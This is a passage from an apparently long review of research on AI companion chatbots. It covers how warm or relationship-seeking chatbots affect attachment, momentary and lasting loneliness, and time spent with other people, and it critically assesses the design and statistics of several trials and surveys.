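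These figures are not rates of addiction. One user wrote that sending a companion a picture of a burrito had left them blushing and distracted at work. Agarwal and colleagues counted this as two signs of addiction, but most people would call it a crush. The model's labels also matched human judgments only 80% of the time, and people with extreme experiences may be more likely to post. The study is more useful for comparing roles than for estimating how many users are dependent.

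### Four weeks with a chatbot that seeks a relationship

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots gives better evidence of what causes attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,028 adults in Britain, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. All the chatbots ran on the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, but the researchers adjusted its internal calculations to create five versions, from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed lived experience and gradually revealed more about themselves. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and let only some of the chatbots remember earlier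 conversations.

Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when conversations ended. This separation distress was about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. Participants also felt about 10 points more understood by the relationship-seeking versions. Attachment peaked with a moderately relationship-seeking version rather than the warmest one. Kirk and colleagues estimate that typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level.

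Over the month, people's enjoyment fell while their attachment grew. The relationship-seeking versions began with an 11-point lead in how engaging people found them, which shrank to 4 points by the twentieth session. Participants also felt less understood. Separation distress rose, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. The researchers describe this as a gap between "liking" and "wanting", since people wanted to continue something they enjoyed less than before.

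At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Those who said goodbye had reported much more separation distress (66 versus 36), which suggests that the ratings captured a real feeling. People in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once were about half as likely to say goodbye. But overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the cold ones, so some may have done it out of politeness.

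About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues consider a signal of dependency. That figure means little alone, because roughly a quarter of people would show this pattern if their ratings changed at random. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person in every 23 showed the pattern when using a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and about one more in every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. Reliance on the chatbot, such as acting on its advice or wanting to discuss problems with it between sessions, was also about 9 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics.

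This extra attachment brought no detectable improvement in emotional or social health. People who talked about emotions ended the month with slightly lower emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who talked about politics. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that they missed an improvement rather than got worse, but the researchers did not randomly assign people between the single-conversation and month-long studies.

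The trial shows that a chatbot's behaviour can cause at least mild attachment. It can't show whether users became as attached as they would have to a person, because no group spent the four weeks talking to a person.

### Can people be attached to something that has no needs?

*Human-AI attachment* (Shu, Lai and He, 2026) defines attachment to an AI as a one-way emotional bond that people form by interacting with it directly. By this definition, people can be attached to a chatbot even though it needs nothing in return. Bowlby's original theory partly supports this definition, since a baby becomes attached to a parent because the parent provides safety, not because the baby can look after the parent.

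Attachment between adults usually involves more than seeking comfort. Xie and Pentina explain that romantic attachment also includes caregiving and sexual attraction, and partners take turns comforting each other. A chatbot can act as if it needs care, but nothing happens to it if the user doesn't provide any. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?* contrasts the mutual effort of human relationships with the steady performance of a chatbot that never tires. People who have experienced emotional neglect may find this reliability restorative. Their bond with a chatbot may resemble a child's attachment to a parent more than an adult's attachment to a partner, although a parent, unlike a chatbot, can also protect the child from danger.

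A stricter test of attachment requires evidence of security instead of mutual need. In *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*, Khan and Blagrove (2026) apply criteria from the psychologist Mary Ainsworth. She described an affectional bond as lasting, emotionally significant and specific to one figure, with a wish to stay close and distress at separation. It becomes an attachment only if the person also seeks security and comfort from the figure and uses it as a base for exploration. Khan and Blagrove, who write mainly about robots, argue that researchers must observe this in people's behaviour when they are under threat or distressed, and that heavy use and reports of feeling close are not enough. They agree with an earlier review that no current relationship between a human and a robot meets this standard.

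By that standard, the research suggests that some users form a strong bond with chatbots, but it does not yet establish full attachment. Users seek comfort from their companions and grieve when they change, but there is little evidence that companions make them more confident elsewhere. It is also unclear how much the bond depends on the particular companion. Replika users mourned a character that had changed within the same app, which suggests that another chatbot would not easily have replaced it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, however, whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations made little difference to how attached people became, so newer users may become attached to a warm style of reply more than to a particular companion.

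Researchers could test this by giving long-term users a stressful task and then letting them choose to contact their own companion, an equally warm chatbot that doesn't know them, or a close friend. If users had no preference between the two chatbots, the bond would not meet Ainsworth's requirement that an attachment be specific to one figure. If they chose their own companion over the friend, and then approached the next difficult task with more confidence, the case for full attachment would be much stronger.

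## Does talking to a chatbot reduce loneliness as much as talking to a person?

The best evidence on whether chatbots reduce loneliness comes from randomised experiments, since a strong attachment to a chatbot doesn't show that it makes anyone less lonely. In one experiment, a chatbot lowered loneliness about as much as a human stranger did, while in another only the human helped. Much of this conflict disappears when we separate how lonely people feel minutes after a chat from how lonely they are in general a few weeks later.

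### Fifteen minutes of company

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues assigned people from a website for paid online tasks to one of five 15-minute activities. Some talked to a chatbot, either knowing what it was or believing it was a person. Others texted another participant, used YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT. Before and after the activity, everyone answered three questions from the UCLA Loneliness Scale about how they felt at that moment.

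| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before (out of 100) | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Talking to a chatbot they thought was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Texting another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| Using YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by almost the same amount after talking to the chatbot as after texting a person, and De Freitas and colleagues concluded that the two were on a par. But they tested the change within each activity separately, and the groups were small. Their statistics imply a margin of error of almost 7 points on the difference between the chatbot and the person. That is as large as the drop in loneliness itself, so texting a person could have been twice as helpful as the chatbot, or hardly helpful at all. By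 the same calculation, the chatbot clearly did better than sitting alone, but its lead over YouTube could be due to chance.

Loneliness fell most among people who mistook the chatbot for a person, but this result is the least reliable of the five groups' results. Only 37% of the people the researchers tried to deceive believed they were talking to a person, and the researchers analysed only those. They also moved people into this group when no human partner turned up within a minute. They excluded about half of all recruits, mostly for misunderstanding one confusing question, though the results held when they included these people.

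The human partners set a low standard for comparison because each was an anonymous worker who was there for the same small payment and whom the participant would never meet again.

### Feeling heard

In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues examined why a chatbot helps. They gave 1,381 people 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all running on the more advanced GPT-4. Jessie was a caring companion. A general assistant helped with any topic but kept its replies formal and unemotional. A restricted chatbot converted units, did simple arithmetic, corrected grammar and declined every other request.

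Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with Jessie and by 2.1 with the assistant, and did not change detectably with the restricted chatbot. Participants also rated how much they had felt heard, for example whether the chatbot had put itself in their shoes. Jessie averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the restricted chatbot 12. Feeling heard accounted for more than twice as much of Jessie's advantage as conversational skills such as keeping track of context.

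This fits the intimacy model and Telari and colleagues' finding that warm replies create closeness. But as in Telari's experiments, a good mood could have made participants feel both more heard and less lonely. The two unemotional chatbots also showed machine-like notices such as "Processing your request, please wait", while Jessie had a name and appeared to be writing, so part of the gap may come from these reminders that the partner was a machine.

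Asking people about loneliness just before a chat could also make them look for an improvement. To check this, the researchers had 713 people talk to Jessie or the restricted chatbot and asked about loneliness only afterwards. Jessie's users still reported much less loneliness (25.6 against 36.9). The version in the Journal of Consumer Research, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), adds that self-disclosure and distraction alone don't explain the benefit.

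### A week of daily chats

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the relief continued by having one group talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. Jessie now kept a running summary of what it had learned about each user. A control group did nothing but answer the loneliness questions once a day. In all, 314 chatbot users and 362 controls completed the seven days.

Users' loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. It dropped every day, most sharply on the first. After their chats, users were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was clear on four of the seven days. Another group, who only imagined a week of chats, predicted a smaller daily benefit than the users got. Raveendhran and Foulk likewise found that people have low expectations of AI.

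The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day's chat, however. The control group's loneliness was 37.1 on the second day and 33.1 on the fifth, so users apparently came to each chat about as lonely as people who never chatted. The gap between the control group's scores and the users' after-chat scores didn't widen over the week, as it would have if each day's relief had added to the last.

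Loneliness fell gradually over the seven days in both the chatbot group and the control group. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring, as if someone were checking in on them. Without a control group, this decline would have looked like a lasting benefit of the chatbot.

The control group is less useful for explaining the drop in loneliness after each chat, because its members spent about a minute and a half a day on the study, compared with about 20 minutes for the chatbot users. A phone game or a walk might also have left people feeling better than a questionnaire did. More chatbot users than controls dropped out (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers matched the two groups on demographics.

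The 2024 draft concluded that AI companions reduce loneliness over a day and a week. The published version is more cautious. Its abstract refers to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use", and the passage that Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes from the paper also refers to "momentary feelings of loneliness".

### Two weeks with a peer, a chatbot or a journal

The University of British Columbia student trial mentioned earlier measured lasting loneliness and included a better human partner. The psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues recruited 296 students in their first semester, when many have just left their friends and families. Every day for two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, students texted another first-year student chosen at random, chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, or wrote one sentence about their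 day. They completed the UCLA scale before the study and again on day 15.

Only the students who texted a peer became noticeably less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that their loneliness fell by about 9% over two weeks, compared with about 2% both for students who texted the chatbot, Sam, and for those who wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students in both chat groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the amount of messaging doesn't explain the difference between them.

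In the short run, students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than after journaling. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that negative mood fell by a similar amount after texting a peer. But Li told Hepburn in *Who Reduces Loneliness Better — an AI Chatbot or a Peer?* that only the peer group also felt less isolated and more positive overall. Li compared the chatbot to a "digital painkiller" that relieves a symptom for a while.

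A lack of warmth can't easily explain Sam's failure. The researchers designed it as an ideal friend that listens, validates feelings and asks follow-up questions. They had a GPT model rate about 2,000 of the daily conversations, and Sam's messages scored higher for empathy than those of the human partners. Sam also ran on a GPT model, which may have helped its score, but human judges in other experiments have also preferred AI's empathetic writing. If warm, validating replies were enough to reduce lasting loneliness, Sam should have done at least as well as the human partners. Students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a peer, and Li suspects that Sam failed because students lacked the chance to support someone in return.

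The chat rooms stayed open for another week after the two weeks ended. A third of the students with a human partner kept using them, compared with 14% of those with Sam and 3% of those with a journal.

The trial had only about a hundred students in each group, so it could have missed a small benefit from the chatbot. The peer group also had fewer independent cases than its size suggests, because each conversation was between two of its members and an exceptionally good or bad match would have changed both their scores. The researchers caution that the trial doesn't show that chatbots are harmful or make people lonelier.

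### Was it the human, or the chance of a friend?

A fellow student can become a real friend, invite someone to a game night or introduce them to others, and about a third of the human pairs exchanged contact details. This makes the comparison an unfair test of whether a person's messages comfort people more than a chatbot's, because only the human partners also offered the prospect of a social life. But that prospect is part of what human contact provides, so removing it would make the comparison less realistic for deciding how a lonely student should spend ten minutes a day.

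Researchers could separate the effect of the messages from the effect of being able to stay in touch by pairing some students with peers at a distant university, under false names and with no way to continue contact. If loneliness still fell, the messages would explain the benefit. Researchers could also check whether loneliness fell mainly among the pairs who had swapped contact details.

The peers had two further advantages. Petrova notes that partners met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, so each student could picture the other's face. They were also going through the same upheaval, so if a student mentioned being homesick, the partner could truthfully answer "me too". The result may therefore not apply to a stranger of another age in another city, although many reports of the trial describe the partner simply as a stranger.

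Sam's memory is another possible weakness, because a chatbot that forgot earlier conversations could hardly build a relationship with a student and would be a poor stand-in for commercial companions. Li told Hepburn that computer scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had given Sam a memory, and that it could return to a subject from three days earlier, such as a barbecue, but it is less clear how reliably it did so. Still, forgetfulness is unlikely to explain the result. When Kirk and colleagues gave only some chatbots access to earlier conversations, participants noticed the difference, but it had no detectable effect on their social or emotional health.

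The objection that students have many other chances for contact is harder to dismiss. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, told UBC News that AI companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. Most students in the trial were not very lonely at the start, so they had less room to improve, though the peer group improved from the same starting point. A student surrounded by classmates may also gain more from being paired with one than a housebound person could.

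Trials with older adults don't yet show whether chatbots reduce loneliness. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three randomised trials of chatbots and similar systems, including robots, with 190 people in total. The average effect was a reduction in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, but the margin of error ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the true effect could be a very large benefit or a serious harm.

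### Longer trials and their control groups

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to the companion app Replika or playing New York Times word games such as Wordle. Participants sent in screenshots as proof, and 155 finished the study.

The Replika and word-game groups did not differ detectably in loneliness or in social health, which covers friendships, family relationships and belonging to a community. Word games are a sensible control because they also involve typing alone on a device and offer something new each day, but involve no conversation. The trial could have missed a modest effect of Replika in either direction, because groups of about 78 can reliably reveal only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. The drop in loneliness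 that De Freitas and colleagues found after 15 minutes with a chatbot was about 0.25 standard deviations.

After one week and again after two, the Replika group did report a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week). The difference was no longer detectable by day 21. Talking to Replika may have made people want more human contact, which would be good if they acted on it, or left them wanting something it hadn't provided.

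Participants who saw Replika as more human-like were more likely to think it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better than other users'. Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. De Freitas says this complicates the idea that AI companions are inherently addictive.

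Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a much bigger trial, with 981 people over four weeks, but it had no chatbot-free group because everyone was supposed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

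Participants ended the month very slightly less lonely and also socialised slightly less with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. In De Freitas's seven-day experiment, loneliness fell even among people who only answered questions, which shows that it can fall without a chatbot.

Random assignment allows comparisons between the versions of ChatGPT. People who used either voice ended slightly less lonely than people who typed. Those given personal topics ended slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, which is some evidence against the idea that confiding in a chatbot relieves loneliness. However, both results come from an analysis that adjusts for how long people used ChatGPT, which the assigned version affected. Adjusting for something the experiment changed can create or hide a difference, so both results are less reliable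 than a direct comparison of the groups.

The trial's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier and socialised less. But participants chose how long to talk, so this doesn't show that longer use caused either outcome.

A chatbot's warmth seems to matter a good deal in the minutes after a conversation but very little over a month. Kirk and colleagues also gave everyone a chatbot, but they compared warm, relationship-seeking versions with cold ones. The warm versions left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation (by 2.5 points out of 100), and this benefit shrank over later sessions. After a month, the difference in social health, which combined loneliness with contact with family and friends, was 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. The trial had over 2,000 participants, enough to rule out all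 but a very small effect. De Freitas's experiment measured momentary loneliness, which a warm chatbot reduced four times as much as an unemotional assistant did.

The largest experiment had the least encouraging result. Fortune (2026) reports that three researchers in CESifo, an economics research network, followed 12,365 French adults for 28 days. Half had personal conversations with AI chatbots while the rest went about their normal lives. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations but reported a rise in loneliness. An experiment of that size can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the rise could be real but too small for the other trials to detect. The control group also spent the time as they normally would, which could include ringing a friend, instead of playing word games. This design can therefore pick up a loss of human contact that a comparison with Wordle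 would miss.

### Why the results differ

The trials are easier to compare side by side.

| Trial | What the comparison group did | When people rated their loneliness | Result for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, 15 minutes | Texted a stranger, used YouTube or did nothing | Minutes after the activity | Similar to a stranger, better than nothing |
| De Freitas and colleagues, 7 days | Answered questions | Before and after each chat | Relief after chats, with no build-up |
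| Li and colleagues, 2 weeks | Texted a peer or wrote a sentence | The day after the two weeks ended | No better than writing, unlike the peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano, 3 weeks | Played word games | Once a week | No detectable difference |
| Fang and colleagues, 4 weeks | Used another version of ChatGPT | End of the month | Unknown without a chatbot-free group |
| Kirk and colleagues, 4 weeks | Used a colder chatbot | End of the month | No detectable benefit from warmth |
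| CESifo researchers, 4 weeks | Lived as usual | End of the month | Lonelier |

The favourable results all come from ratings made within minutes of a chat. Li's trial is the best reason to think that timing matters, because it measured both immediate and later outcomes in the same students. Sam and the human peers eased negative mood about equally right after a conversation, but only the peers had reduced loneliness two weeks later.

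Brief relief can leave average loneliness almost unchanged, even if it recurs every day. Suppose the nurse's evening chat lowers her loneliness by 6 points out of 100 for two hours. Averaged over 16 waking hours, that is a reduction of 6 × 2/16, or 0.75 points, which none of these trials would reliably detect. The chat would help her every evening, but if asked at the end of the month how often she lacked companionship, she would probably give the same answer as before.

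Texting a peer can change the answer more directly, because after two weeks a student who had nobody to talk to on campus knows somebody there. A chatbot could have the same effect if the user came to count it as company, as long-term Replika users may. New users whom researchers assigned to a chatbot apparently don't see it that way, at least within a few weeks.

The human partner also differed between the experiments, so timing may not be the whole explanation. De Freitas's participants texted an anonymous worker once, for 15 minutes, while Li's students had the same partner every day and might run into them on campus. A chatbot could reduce both momentary and lasting loneliness as much as the anonymous worker does, but still less than the classmate does. To test this, researchers would need to compare a chatbot with both kinds of partner in one trial and measure momentary and lasting loneliness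 for each.

Differences between the samples probably matter less for the overall pattern. Adults recruited online, Canadian students and a broad sample of the British public all showed some short-term benefit, but none showed a lasting benefit that researchers could attribute to the chatbot. However, few of these people had sought out a companion chatbot, and the trials lasted a month at most, so the evidence on longer periods comes from surveys repeated over a year.

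No trial assigned anyone to spend the time with a close friend. Li's result suggests that, over two weeks, people who could text a classmate or a neighbour would do better to text that person than a chatbot, even if they barely know them. For people with nobody to text, the more relevant comparisons are with the journal and the word games, and chatbots have so far shown no lasting advantage over either. A chatbot can still make a bad evening easier, and someone who is alone may reasonably value that for its own sake.

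## What happens to well-being and human contact over months of use?

A chatbot could comfort someone every evening and still leave them lonelier after a year if the chats replace time with people, which is called social displacement. But heavy users could also be lonelier because loneliness led them to the chatbot (reverse causation), or because something else caused both the loneliness and the heavy use. For example, if the nurse's hospital changes its shifts so that she no longer finishes work at the same time as her friends, the new rota could make her both feel lonelier and chat more.

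All three explanations predict that people who use chatbots more will see other people less and feel worse, so this pattern alone doesn't favour any of them. Researchers have tried to distinguish between the explanations by following the same people for a year and by randomly assigning people to stop using AI.

### Which comes first, loneliness or chatbot use?

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times in a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. Each survey asked how emotionally isolated people had felt over the past four months and how often they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as having regular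 social conversations, seeking company and asking for advice on life decisions. In any one survey, 26% to 30% of participants reported some social use.

People who felt more isolated in one survey tended to report more social use of chatbots four months later. People whose chatbot use had increased also tended to feel more isolated in the next survey. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and about the same size.

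When Folk and Dunn replaced the single question about isolation with a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more no longer significantly predicted feeling less connected. Dunn's explanation, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, is that people's sense of connection is a more stable part of how they see themselves, so a chatbot is unlikely to change it much in a few months. That is plausible, but a single question also gives noisier answers than a broader measure, and testing two measures makes it more likely that a link will appear by chance. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution. Their evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is stronger than their evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness, because it held for both measures.

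The surveys also asked about major life events, such as moving, breaking up or becoming a parent, because these might make people both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot. Breakups tended to lower people's sense of connection, but none of these events led to more chatbot use, so a breakup is unlikely to explain the results. But a slowly fading friendship could also make people lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot, and people wouldn't report it as an event in such a survey.

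If isolation increases chatbot use and chatbot use increases isolation, lonely people might get caught in a spiral. Folk avoids that word because other changes in people's lives could cause both. The small size of the effects is another reason to avoid it. Suppose, for illustration, that a rise of one standard deviation in isolation led to 0.1 standard deviations more chatbot use four months later, and that the effect of use on isolation was equally large. After eight months, the original rise would have added only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 standard deviations of isolation through chatbot use. A loop this weak dies out instead of accelerating, although some people may respond much more strongly than the average.

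A shorter study had a partly opposite result. Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 students in China three times, about eight weeks apart. Students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second survey were less lonely in the third, after accounting for their earlier loneliness. However, students who felt more supported also became more anxious about social interaction, and greater anxiety predicted more loneliness later.

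The two studies may differ because they measured different things. Folk and Dunn asked how often people used chatbots socially, whereas Hu asked how much support students felt they got. A student who has one short chat and finds it very comforting would score low on the first measure and high on the second. Hu also recruited whole classes but could not account for similarities between classmates, so the results may look more certain than they are. The rise in anxiety doesn't show that chatbots replaced time with other people, because Hu did not measure that time.

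### Does less human contact explain lower well-being?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, did ask about time with other people. They surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about 12 months later. An earlier Character.AI study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, by many of the same researchers, had surveyed users only once.

They measured how intensely people used chatbots, how far they used them for companionship, and how willing they were to disclose personal things to them. The intensity measure combined daily time with answers to questions such as whether the chatbots had become part of the person's routine. The well-being score averaged six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and social support.

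How intensively people used chatbots at the start of the year did not directly predict their well-being at the end. The link was −0.03 standard deviations, after accounting for earlier well-being and later use, and could easily be due to chance. But people who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and intensive users at that point had slightly lower well-being (−0.08). Zhang and colleagues conclude that sustained use is associated with lower well-being.

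They then tested whether less contact with people could explain this. In the second survey, participants estimated how long they spent with others in person each day, from under ten minutes to more than three hours. People one standard deviation higher in intensity of chatbot use spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. People one standard deviation higher in time with others scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on well-being, after accounting for their chatbot use and earlier well-being. Multiplying −0.17 by 0.14 gives an indirect effect of about −0.02, which is the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being attributed to time with others.

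| Measure of chatbot use | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and well-being | Indirect effect (product) | Link with well-being that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.05 |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 | −0.05 |

*All figures are in standard deviations.*

The indirect effect is statistically significant but tiny. A drop of 0.024 standard deviations would move an average person from the 50th percentile of well-being to the 49th. That is about 0.03 points on the seven-point scale, based on the standard deviation of about 1.4 points implied by the spread of answers in the second survey. By comparison, people who had been one standard deviation higher in well-being a year earlier were still 0.73 standard deviations higher.

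Lower in-person interaction explains only about 28% of the link between intensity of chatbot use and well-being, although according to the paper's abstract it "mainly explained" the links between chatbot use and well-being. Time in person accounts for −0.024 of the link with intensity, and −0.06 remains. The remaining part was not statistically significant, but that doesn't make it zero. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots at the second survey, it was −0.11 and significant. Most of the link must therefore come from something else, such as other effects of the chatbots or differences between heavy and light users.

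The direction of the effects is also uncertain, because the calculation takes chatbot use, time spent with people in person and well-being from the same survey. Someone whose friends moved away might see fewer people, feel worse and use the chatbot more, and her answers would fit the calculation just as well. The researchers did not ask about time in person in the first survey, so they can't show whether heavy users' contact with people had fallen over the year or had always been low.

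To check whether timing mattered, Zhang and colleagues simulated how much people might have used chatbots at points between the two surveys. The link with well-being stayed negative but weakened as the simulated use came closer to the first survey's figures. This would happen if chatbot use and well-being both responded to other things going on in people's lives at the time, or if chatbots had a real effect that faded quickly.

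Only 37% of the original participants returned. Much of the loss occurred because about 60% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, the recruitment website. But intensive users were less likely to return, so the study lost many of the people most relevant to its question. People with higher well-being were also less likely to return, which makes the raw averages misleading. Average agreement with "I am satisfied with my life" fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that fall may reflect who came back. The researchers adjusted their main results for the differences they had measured, but this can't correct for other differences between those who returned and those who didn't.

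### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment rules out reverse causation because it doesn't depend on participants' social lives. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the other 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for new messages, including those sent from other devices.

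| Outcome | Effect of two weeks without AI (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The effect on loneliness would move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The difference in time spent socialising was not significant over the whole period, but it grew as the two weeks went on. Mood and general well-being did not detectably improve.

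Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of participants, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore tests whether AI displaces human contact, not whether a companion chatbot is good or bad for its users. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe instead of calling a parent misses the conversation they would have had.

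Some participants described this. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the answers mentioned asking people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Another 18.8% described seeking more contact in general, and 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions. About 42% reported little or no change.

During the break from AI, loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, regardless of how much time they spent on it each day. The heaviest daily users did not benefit most, as would be expected if AI simply took up time that people would have spent with others. This suggests that AI use may change people's habit of asking others for things more than it changes the number of hours they have available.

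The experiment has some weaknesses. Participants knew how long they had to go without AI, and those who gave it up for two weeks may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The final survey was completed by 86% of the two-week group but only 74% of the one-day group, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Everyone had also agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes the people who would have missed it most. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the effect on loneliness was a third of that, so the result needs repeating.

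Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness between the groups was 0.16 standard deviations, although participants could use AI again. The two-week group reported using it less than the other group, but records from participants who shared their ChatGPT data showed no clear difference. The two-week group may have kept up the habit of turning to people. However, only 442 of the 625 participants answered this survey, so the benefit could also appear to have grown because of who replied.

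We can't assume that giving up a companion chatbot would have the same effect. A companion might displace more human contact than an assistant because it offers conversation for its own sake, or less if the user has nobody else to talk to. Losing it could also hurt, as it did for the Replika users who mourned their changed characters in 2023. A break might therefore make people both more sociable and more unhappy.

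Trials that introduce people to a companion chatbot are also a weak test of whether long-term use displaces time with other people. Guingrich and Graziano found no detectable effect on social health after three weeks of Replika, but their participants had to use it for only ten minutes a day. Character.AI's chief executive reported average use of about 120 minutes a day, which leaves much less time for other people.

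### Less time for people, or less interest in them?

A chatbot could reduce human contact by taking up time or by making people less interested in company. Shaphali Gupta and colleagues studied the second possibility in the journal Psychology & Marketing. They asked 167 students to imagine feeling lonely and talking to either an emotionally intelligent chatbot or a more generic one (described in Petrova, 2026, *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*). Students who imagined the emotionally intelligent one expected better psychological well-being, such as happiness and a sense of purpose, but worse social well-being, meaning their connection with friends, family and community. Feeling close to the chatbot accounted for both expectations.

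In a second experiment, with 350 students, some imagined the chatbot sitting beside them through augmented reality, which overlays digital images on the real world. Both effects became stronger.

The headline of Petrova (2026), *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, goes much further than the experiments. They recorded what students expected from a chatbot they had only imagined, and such expectations can be wrong. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long study, people who imagined daily chats expected less relief from loneliness than actual users got. Posts that Gupta's team collected from Replika users are better evidence of real harm to offline connections, although they can't show how common it is. One user reported being "hardly left with any time to talk to my friends" (quoted in Petrova, 2026).

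Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, interviewed 18 users of companion apps and heard about both lost and increased interest in human contact. One young woman no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first but usually ended up in bed, chatting with Replika. Another user's conversations with a friend kept fizzling out. He practised with a fictional character who resembled her, which helped him organise his thoughts.

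In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone, then used AI either to prepare for it or to do something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Dunn, one of the researchers, thinks AI mainly helped them work out how to start. This suggests that AI can increase human contact as well as reduce it, depending partly on whether people use it to prepare for conversations or to avoid them.

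### Lonelier after starting, or starting because they were lonely?

Yuan and colleagues also compared what people wrote on Reddit before and after they began posting about Replika. They identified 3,451 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", and kept 1,984 after matching them with three groups of other Reddit users. One group posted about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third about neither. They matched users on how much they posted, the words they used and signs of poor mental health in their earlier posts.

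The researchers then used software to search for language typical of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts in the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika community. They subtracted the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users, a method called difference-in-differences. This removes constant differences between the groups, such as one always being gloomier.

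The share of Replika users' posts containing lonely language rose by about half a percentage point relative to all three comparison groups. The share containing suicidal language rose by 0.6 to 1.4 points. The study also reports that lonely language was 63% to 106% higher than in the comparison groups, but these figures look much larger because such posts are rare.

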